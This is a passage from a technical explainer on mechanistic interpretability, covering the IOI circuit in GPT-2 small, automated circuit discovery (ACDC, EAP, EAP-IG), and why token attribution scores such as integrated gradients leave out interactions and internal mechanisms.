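Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive direct effect on the logits. On average, they gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's matrices, as if the head attended to nothing else. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers also attend to names but write the opposite of what they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces the penalty for wrong guesses in training.

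**Suppressing the repeated name.** Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching into the name movers' query vectors, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which gave about half of their attention to the second "John". When they patched these routes, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

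The S-inhibition heads collect information at the second "John" that two groups of earlier heads put there. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while induction heads attend to the word after the first "John". An induction head normally helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and raises its logit. To do this, it needs a previous token head to have stored information about "A" at the position of "B". In the IOI prompt, "A" is "John" and "B" is "went", but the induction heads' output marks "John" as repeated instead of predicting "went".

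**Passing on a position.** The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first occurred. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four heads from altered prompts. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" repeats the same name but has it first in a different position. Patching from prompts like this one moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Patching from prompts with random names in the original positions only lowered it to 2.45. Across six combinations, the logit difference was roughly

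$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, random or reversed. The position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" and not an absolute position.

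A list of token scores cannot show most of this. The position signal and the name signal both reach the S-inhibition heads from the second "John", so a single score covers both. "Mary" also gets only one score, although the name movers and the negative name movers use it in opposite ways. The score for "went" could correctly be close to zero if replacing it with "walked" barely changes the answer, even though the vector at that position carries information about "John" to the induction heads. These scores can all be correct, since they measure how much each word in the prompt affects the answer.

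If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, as in this account, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues also tested this prediction by inserting "Mary had a good day" before "John gave". The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name received the higher logit 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

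### Faithfulness and the backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining heads produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. They left all the MLP layers intact, and the model can't do the task with only the first one. The experiment therefore tests whether they chose the right heads, but it doesn't explain what the MLPs do.

A worse circuit also scored well on this test. A smaller version without the negative heads, the backup heads and some of the less clear-cut heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the smaller circuit did clearly worse than the 26-head one. But when they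 searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made even the 26-head circuit differ from the model by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The backup heads show why the circuit can behave differently from the full model. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy "Mary" to the output, and one of the negative name movers had switched to supporting the right answer. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four are more varied, including two that attend equally to both names and copy both. Wang and colleagues suspect that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test the idea.

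Self-repair makes important heads look unimportant. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit difference, and the backup heads add 1.4 when it is removed. The measured drop is only 0.6. This proportion is realistic, since Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which compensation offset about 70% of the loss. The backup heads are even harder to find, because removing one changes little while the name movers are working. The two groups form an OR gate, so noising only one group can miss its contribution while the other still works.

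Path patching to the logits avoids part of the problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so the backups can't compensate. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way, but to find the backups they had to remove the name movers and repeat the search. Nobody can do this for every possible group of heads, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets.

### Automating the search with ACDC

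Tracing the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries replacing each incoming edge with its value on a counterfactual input and compares the model's predictions before and after. It removes the edge for good if

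$$D(H \text{ without the edge}) - D(H) < \tau.$$

Here $H$ is what remains of the network so far, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far $H$'s next-token probabilities are from the full model's. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, and ACDC runs the model over the set of prompts once for each edge it considers. One IOI search on a coarser network that didn't separate those inputs took eight minutes with 50 prompts on an A100 GPU. Some searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Gradient-based estimates avoid most of these runs.

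The eight-minute search found nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit. On another task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. ACDC is better at avoiding irrelevant parts than at finding all the relevant ones. It recovered the negative name movers only at a very low threshold, which also brought in many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

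ACDC also fails on OR gates. It removes the first of the two inputs it tests because the second is enough to produce the output, and then has to keep the second. The circuit it returns works but includes only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer built to contain an OR gate.

### Testing whether a component carries a named variable

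An interchange intervention tests a specific claim about what information a component carries, by predicting the exact output after a swap. Mueller and colleagues use two-digit addition as an example. The usual school method adds the units, carries a 1 if they reach 10, and then adds the tens. If the numbers have tens digits $a_{10}$ and $b_{10}$, units digits $a_1$ and $b_1$, and a carry $c$ of 0 or 1, the answer is

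$$10\,(a_{10} + b_{10} + c) + \big((a_1 + b_1) \bmod 10\big).$$

For 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the carry is $c = 1$ and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, $c = 0$. If someone adding 17 + 25 used the carry from 30 + 47, they would get 32.

Suppose a researcher believes certain features of a language model's residual stream hold the carry. They run the model on 30 + 47, save those features, and insert them into a run on 17 + 25. If the claim is right, the model should drop the carry and answer 32. An answer of 77 would mean the features carry the whole result of the other sum, and 42 would mean they don't affect the carry. Features from a sum that also carries, such as 18 + 36, should leave the answer at 42.

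The school method is a causal abstraction of the model if swaps like these have the same effect on both. Researchers measure this as the proportion of pairs for which the two answers match. Half of randomly chosen pairs have the same carry, so a patch that did nothing would still give the expected answer for those. Mueller and colleagues therefore included pairs for which the answer had to change.

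The interventions showed little sign of a carry. The results for Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance, and those for Llama 3.1 8B were only slightly encouraging. These models may add in some other way, or they may represent the carry in a form that the methods could not detect. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in activation space to swap by training them to make the swaps succeed, so a success only counts if it holds on pairs outside the training set.

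Multiple-choice questions gave much clearer results. Suppose the right answer to one question is D, from options A to D, and the right answer to another is X, the second of options W to Z. If a researcher copies features from the W–Z question to the A–D question, the model should output B if those features carry the answer's position and X if they carry its letter. Mueller and colleagues found good evidence that several models first represent the position and then look up the letter. They also applied the method to the four S-inhibition heads. When they assigned each whole head to a single signal, the best match had three heads carrying the position of "John" and one carrying the name, but selecting features within the heads worked better.

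### What depends on the counterfactual

The table shows what patching can trace with different counterfactual inputs. It adapts some of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave".

| Counterfactual input | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary gave" | The right name and its position | Both together |
| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | The right name, but not its position | The identity of the name |
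| "Mary and John … Alice gave" | Neither name is repeated | The detection of a repeated name |
| "Alice and Bob … Carol gave" | All the names | Every part of the mechanism that depends on the names |

Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of counterfactual matters. They restored one head at a time on prompts of the first kind and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, they found all three name movers with almost every version of the method. A researcher who used only the first counterfactual could have concluded that most of the name movers, which write the answer, were unimportant.

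Corrupting the prompt with random noise causes a different problem, because the noise can disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. Some early studies added noise to a word's embedding to avoid needing a matched prompt. When Zhang and Nanda did this to the second "John", the name movers divided their attention almost equally between the two names, which they don't do on ordinary IOI prompts. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it after an ordinary swap of names.

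Even a well-chosen comparison measures each component's effect with the rest of the network in a particular state. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching a single place in the network can't in general show whether a head's effect will carry over when researchers combine many such measurements into a circuit. For example, the individual effects of the three name movers reveal little about what happens when all three are missing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, therefore asks for several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects hold on new prompts.

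### Names for components

Names such as "duplicate token head" are researchers' interpretations of these measurements. Wang and colleagues list several checks they didn't have time to run, including whether the duplicate token heads copy position information. They also don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". On the confusing prompts that repeat both names, these heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

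Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much the standard description of induction heads leaves out, using two such heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In that description, an induction head compares the current token with information from a previous token head, then copies the token it finds. The researchers kept only the routes that this description needs and gave all the others unrelated text. The description scored 28% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter and 100% matches the original model on every example.

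Part of the gap arose because some first-layer heads attend largely to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the same token, which the induction heads can use as well as the original. Including such routes raised the score to 49%. The induction heads do perform induction, but much of their effect on the model's predictions depends on information that the standard description omits.

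## What token scores leave out about interactions between components

A token's score adds up all of the token's effects on the target score, so it doesn't show how those effects depend on other tokens or how they travel through the network. Functions with one or two inputs are enough to demonstrate this, and they are simple enough to check by hand.

### Needing both inputs or only one

Take two inputs that equal 1 in the prompt and 0 in the baseline, and consider three functions:

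$$f_{\text{both}} = x_1x_2, \qquad f_{\text{sum}} = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}, \qquad f_{\text{either}} = x_1+x_2-x_1x_2.$$

All three functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the prompt. $f_{\text{both}}$ reaches 1 only with both inputs, $f_{\text{either}}$ reaches 1 with just one of them, and $f_{\text{sum}}$ gains one half from each.

Along the IG path, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the gradients of the three functions with respect to $x_1$ are $\alpha$, $1/2$ and $1-\alpha$. Each averages 1/2, and the same holds for $x_2$, so IG gives both inputs a score of 1/2 in all three functions. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, including Shapley values, must give the same scores, because each function rises by 1 and is symmetric in its inputs.

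If someone removes one input, the outputs that remain are 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Function | IG score of each input | Drop after removing one input | Drop after removing both | Sum of the single drops minus the joint drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $f_{\text{both}}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_{\text{sum}}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| $f_{\text{either}}$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a model answers a question from two passages. Each passage may contain half of the necessary facts, or each may state the whole answer. IG could give the passages equal scores in both cases, but deleting one passage would ruin the answer only if each contained half of the facts.

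The same functions can describe two attention heads that feed a later component. Patching one head at a time separates the three cases, because the effects are 1, 1/2 and 0. But two heads that do nothing would also have effects of 0, so the result for $f_{\text{either}}$ is misleading on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it.

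Removing both heads together reveals their effect, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger groups. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that patching several components together adds a cross term for each pair, which depends on how one component's activation changes the gradient for the other. Scores for single components omit these terms, so, like token scores, they can hide whether both components are needed or either is enough. Measuring all the cross terms would require second-derivative calculations whose number grows with the square of the number of components.

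Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched for important edges by noising and by denoising. They classed edges found only by noising as AND gates, edges found only by denoising as OR gates, and edges found by both as "ADDER" gates, which combine their inputs like $f_{\text{sum}}$. Then they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

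Removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two edges of an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but this follows partly from how the edges were sorted, since noising had already failed to find them. The functions of the joined components are more informative. In Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

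The ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds. Mueller also expects that several causes of one effect in a neural network will often add up instead of being fully redundant. If so, separate scores describe much of a network's behaviour reasonably well. Backup heads are a known exception, and a list of scores does not show where the exceptions are.

### Different mechanisms for the same function

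Networks A and B each take a single input, $x$. Network A passes $x$ directly to the output. Network B has two hidden units, $h_1 = 3x$ and $h_2 = -2x$, and adds them. Both networks output $x$, so with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, IG gives $x$ a score of 1 in each.

Patching shows how network B differs: $h_1$ and $h_2$ push its output in opposite directions. Setting $h_1$ to its baseline value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to −2, so this unit contributes 3. Setting $h_2$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, so it contributes −2. Similarly, the IOI circuit has name movers that raise the logit of "Mary" and negative name movers that lower it.

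No choice of baseline or number of points would let IG on the inputs tell these networks apart. The argument has three premises:

1. IG on inputs depends only on the gradient of the target score with respect to the inputs.
2. The input-output function determines this gradient.
3. Networks with different mechanisms can compute the same input-output function.

It follows that such networks get identical IG scores, so nobody can work out from the scores which mechanism a network uses.

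Premise 1 follows from the formula for IG, which has no terms that refer to hidden units. IG satisfies implementation invariance because of premise 2. Backpropagation runs through the hidden units, but Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule guarantees the same gradient whether the calculation uses the intermediate steps or skips them.

Networks A and B prove premise 3, though a critic could object that two separately trained language models almost never compute exactly the same function, so their IG scores would usually differ. That difference would come from the functions, and a reader still couldn't infer a mechanism from the scores. Researchers also rarely want to tell two models apart. They usually have several hypotheses about how one model works, and its IG scores are compatible with every mechanism that computes the same function.

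The argument also applies to occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, which only run the model on altered inputs and record the outputs. It doesn't apply to IG on internal activations, because premise 1 is false in that case.

Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance an axiom because they wanted scores for inputs. If training could produce either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, they saw no reason for each input's credit to depend on which set training produced. This is sensible when the question is which words affected the output. They acknowledged that their method did not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

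Giving up the axiom doesn't solve the problem. DeepLIFT, which violates it, gives different scores to these two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

Two networks can give the same output for every input but calculate it differently. In one such pair, at the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. DeepLIFT's scores therefore depend on how the network does the calculation, but a reader can't work out the network's structure from 2 and −1.

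LRP also violates the axiom. In network B, it starts with a relevance of 1 at the output and passes 3 to $h_1$ and −2 to $h_2$. These numbers describe the mechanism correctly, but LRP then adds them at the input. Like IG, it returns one number per token, which here is 1.

### Conclusions that no token expresses

In the school method of addition, the carry affects the answer to "17 + 25", but it can't get a token score because it isn't one of the tokens. The same is true of "Texas" when a model infers it on the way to naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A high score for "Dallas" wouldn't show whether the model had inferred "Texas" or memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

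If $h(x)$ is the intermediate result and $F(x) = g(h(x))$ is the target score, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = g'(h)\,h'(x).$$

One factor describes how the model computes the intermediate result from the input, and the other describes how it computes the output from that result. IG on the inputs uses only their product.

When a model writes "Texas" before it answers, its intermediate conclusion becomes a token that can receive a score. A researcher can study a conclusion that stays inside the network by using the internal activation as the target of attribution and asking what produces it.

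Mueller did this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Earlier work had found a circuit for this behaviour that included a learned feature for the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, so it was unclear how the model computed it. Mueller replaced the usual target, a difference between two logits, with the feature's activation and repeated the search. He found features for specific numbers in the model's first layer, for sequences of numbers in the second, and for increasing sequences in the third.

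His example also shows that a component can matter to an intermediate result without having much effect on the final output. He compares this to a hiker who sees a boulder coming and ducks. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker. In a network, a token can strongly affect one component while another component cancels the effect. The token's score is then correctly close to zero, but it doesn't reveal the effect or its cancellation.

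Token scores can also be computed for an internal feature. They would show which words activate the feature, but only after someone had found it inside the network.

### Scoring pairs of inputs

Attribution researchers have their own answer to the first of these problems. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which score pairs of inputs. An input's IG score is itself a function of all the inputs, so they apply IG a second time to find out how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$. For two different inputs, the result is

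$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

The second derivative measures how the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. For $f_{\text{both}}$, $f_{\text{sum}}$ and $f_{\text{either}}$ it is 1, 0 and −1 everywhere. The average of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so the interaction scores are 1/4, 0 and −1/4. An input's main effect is its IG score minus its interaction scores.

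| Function | Interaction, $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21}$ | Main effect of each input | Total of all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $f_{\text{both}}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| $f_{\text{sum}}$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $f_{\text{either}}$ | −1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The interactions now distinguish functions with identical IG scores, and the total still equals the change from the baseline. The main effects are harder to defend, because half of the output of $f_{\text{both}}$ goes to them even though neither input has any effect alone. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) criticises Integrated Hessians for this and proposes a correction that first assigns the effects of single inputs and pairs directly, which gives the whole output of $f_{\text{both}}$ to the pair.

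Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" is a negative word. A simpler convolutional network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interaction scores suggest that only DistilBERT had learned how negation works, which separate scores for "not" and "bad" would not clearly show.

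That evidence is only about plausibility. In a more objective test on artificial data, where the researchers knew which inputs interacted, Integrated Hessians identified the interactions better than several earlier methods. Networks built from ReLUs have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores. GPT-2 and Llama don't need this step because their activation functions are already smooth.

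The amount of computation is a bigger problem. The 16 tokens of the IOI prompt form 120 pairs, but 1,000 tokens form 499,500, and scoring every pair would still miss interactions among three or more tokens. *SPEX* (2025) uses a sparse Fourier transform to find the few large interactions without measuring every combination. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, while an earlier framework for computing interaction scores could not go beyond about 20.

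These methods still can't distinguish network A from network B. With only one input, there are no pairs to score, and in general Integrated Hessians depends only on derivatives of the input-output function. Scoring larger groups of tokens describes that function more completely but doesn't show how the network computes it.

### Dividing the score among hidden units

Conductance deals with the second problem by recording how much of the IG score passes through each hidden unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to separate the part of the gradient that goes through a unit $h$:

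$$\mathrm{Cond}^h(x) = \sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The derivatives are taken at the same points on the path as in ordinary IG. In network B, the output is $h_1 + h_2$, so $\partial F/\partial h$ is 1 for both units. The derivatives of the units with respect to $x$ are 3 and −2. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0,

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h_1} = 1\times 1\times 3 = 3, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{h_2} = 1\times 1\times(-2) = -2.$$

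These are the effects that patching found, and they add up to the IG score of 1. So IG fails to distinguish the two networks because it scores only the inputs. Scoring the hidden units as well, using the same gradients along the same path, reveals the two routes.

Without the sum over $i$, each pair of input and unit gets a separate score. For the IOI prompt, this could split the score of "Mary" into the positive amount that passes through a name mover and the negative amount that passes through a negative name mover.

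The conductances of a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ if every route from input to output passes through that layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this achieves the conservation that LRP aims for, without special rules for each type of layer. But in a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every attention head and MLP, so the conductances of one layer's heads don't add up to the full difference unless the calculation also includes what bypasses them. Adding conductances across successive layers would count the same contribution more than once.

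Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute with the software they used. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula to

$$\mathrm{Cond}^h(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

To compute conductance, a program runs the model at each point on the path, multiplies the gradient at $h$ by the change in $h$ since the previous point, and adds up the results. This takes about as long as ordinary IG. The calculation also shows that conductance is a form of IG on the hidden layer. Its path is the one the layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line, and it may be curved.

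Arora and colleagues regard conductance as arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network, but recent benchmarks use slightly different versions. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes how researchers adapted IG in 2022 to look for MLP neurons that store facts in language models. They scored the neurons, then suppressed or amplified the highest-scoring ones to check that they mattered. Later work on other kinds of neurons has followed the same procedure, though running a model with billions of parameters many times per example takes a lot of compute.

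### What a conductance score leaves open

The check by intervention is necessary because conductance doesn't always equal the effect of removing a unit. The two agree in network B because its output is the sum of the hidden units. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are hidden units in $f_{\text{either}}$, each has a conductance of 1/2, although removing either one changes nothing. In $f_{\text{both}}$, the conductances are also 1/2, but removing either unit lowers the output by 1. Conductance therefore leaves the same ambiguity between "both" and "either" among components that token scores leave among tokens.

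Tests on image networks show how much this can matter. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The correlation between the effect of removal and the score was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the simpler product of gradient and activation. They argue that removing one filter at a time favours the simpler method. But when Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons together, the sum of the conductances predicted the effect no better than a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. In one of the two layers they tested, DeepLIFT's average error was 43% lower than conductance's. Neither experiment used a language model, so conductance may perform differently on one.

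Conductance also doesn't show what a unit represents. A head with a conductance of 3 on the IOI prompt might carry the name "John", the position where "John" first appeared, or a signal that some name occurred twice. Telling these apart requires experiments with altered prompts, like those Wang and colleagues ran on the S-inhibition heads.

Even such experiments may leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to test every candidate circuit. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and individual circuits had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also passed the interchange tests perfectly,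 each in several places in the network.

Large language models may have fewer equally good explanations, and nobody can search such a model exhaustively to find out. The result still means that more than one mechanism can pass a standard test. Interventions can nevertheless rule some mechanisms out. In network B, patching $h_1$ is enough to refute the claim that $x$ reaches the output by a single route, while the IG score of $x$ is 1 either way.

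## Scoring components and connections with gradients

Patching requires a separate run for each component, which is impractical in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, because each neuron has a separate activation at each position. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all these patches from one backward pass.

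### A first-order estimate of patching

For one component, let $a$ be its activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$ the difference. Write $m(a)$ for the target score as a function of this activation alone, with the later layers computing as usual. Activation patching measures $m(a+\delta) - m(a)$. A Taylor expansion splits this change into terms of increasing order:

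$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \delta\cdot\nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \dots$$

Here $\nabla m(a)$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla m(a).$$

Suppose a head's output is (1, 2) on the original prompt and (0, 4) on the counterfactual one, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output is (3, −1). Patching the head changes its output by (−1, 2), so the estimated effect on the logit difference is −3 − 2 = −5. The estimate is exact if the logit difference changes linearly between the two activations.

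The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Backpropagate from the target score to get the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, take the dot product of the difference and the gradient.

The dot products take little time, so the cost is about two forward passes and one backward pass however many components there are.

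Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this is essentially gradient × input with a baseline. If $a$ is a token's embedding and $a'$ is a vector of zeros, the estimate is $-a\cdot\nabla m(a)$. This is the token's gradient × input score with the sign reversed, because patching measures the effect of removing the embedding rather than its contribution.

Attribution patching is therefore also affected by saturation. If $x$ is a hidden activation in the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, changing $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimated change is 0 because the gradient at 2 is 0.

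Kramár and colleagues sort the components by the size of the estimate, then patch them in that order to measure their true effects. This reveals falsely high estimates with little computation. An important component with an estimate near zero is a more serious problem, because researchers may never get far enough down the list to patch it.

### From components to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Because the residual stream is a sum, patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ can replace $u$'s output in $v$'s input and leave it unchanged everywhere else. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input, the score is

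$$\mathrm{EAP}(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v m .$$

Every edge leaving $u$ uses the same difference, and every edge entering $v$ uses the same gradient. The two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score all 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues count in GPT-2 small. To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest absolute scores.

One experiment compared how well EAP and ACDC, the automated search that patches edges one at a time, recovered the edges of circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. The circuits were for IOI, completing year ranges and completing Python docstrings. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC on the third, although ACDC takes far longer.

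EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared the EAP scores with the effects they measured by patching the edges. The $R^2$ was 0.27, so a straight-line fit explained about a quarter of the variation. The line's slope was 0.531, and they concluded that EAP estimated effects at about twice their true size.

To see why, they gradually moved the activations of the worst-estimated edges from their original to their counterfactual values. The target score changed quickly at first and then levelled off. For example, if the score changes by $2t - t^2$ when the activation has moved a fraction $t$ of the way, the slope at the start is 2 but the total change is 1.

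EAP also fails with the KL divergence, the measure that ACDC normally uses to compare the patched model's predictions with the original ones. Without a patch, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Every edge therefore scores zero.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues reduced both problems by combining EAP with IG. Their method, EAP-IG, moves the token embeddings in $S$ equal steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original one. At each step, it runs the model and computes the gradient at every component's input. If $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, the score of an edge is

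$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla_v m\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{S}(e-e')\big).$$

With one step, the only point on the path is the original prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. With more steps, the method also works with the KL divergence, because the model's predictions at the intermediate points differ from its predictions on the original prompt.

EAP-IG and conductance use gradients along the path differently. Conductance weights each gradient by how far the hidden activation moves at that point on the path, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and stays there in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Its conductance is 1, but its EAP-IG score is 0.5, the average gradient (0.5) times the total change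 (1).

A second form of EAP-IG interpolates internal activations instead of token embeddings. Samuel Marks and colleagues developed it in 2024 for circuits of learned features. It runs the model on the original prompt but sets a component's output to a mixture of its original and counterfactual values. Components that run in parallel, such as the heads of one layer, can share these runs, but components in different layers need separate runs because changing an early layer would also alter the later ones. The number of runs therefore grows with the depth of the model. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, the two forms found about equally faithful circuits.

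It is also possible to apply IG to one head at a time while the rest of the network responds normally. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\int_0^1 \delta\cdot\nabla m(a+t\delta)\,dt = m(a+\delta) - m(a),$$

which is exactly the effect of patching that head. Zhang and Wang use this per-head IG as a standard of accuracy. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. As a shortcut it makes no sense, because patching each head gives the same quantity without approximation in 1,024 forward passes.

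The table shows approximate costs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small.

| Method | What it scores | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Activation patching | 144 heads | 146 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 32,491 edges | 32,493 | 0 |
| Attribution patching or EAP | All components or edges | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, 5 steps | All edges | 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG on activations, 5 steps | All edges | About 125 | About 125 |
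| Per-head IG, 10 steps | 144 heads | About 1,440 | About 1,440 |

EAP-IG on inputs takes much less compute than per-head IG because it changes all components at once. An edge's score therefore reflects gradients taken while all the other components are also changing, and it may not match the effect of patching that edge alone.

### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits directly instead of comparing them with circuits found by hand. They scored edges with EAP, EAP-IG or activation patching and built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit worked. They measured each circuit's faithfulness with the ratio given earlier, replacing the value of every edge outside the circuit with its counterfactual value.

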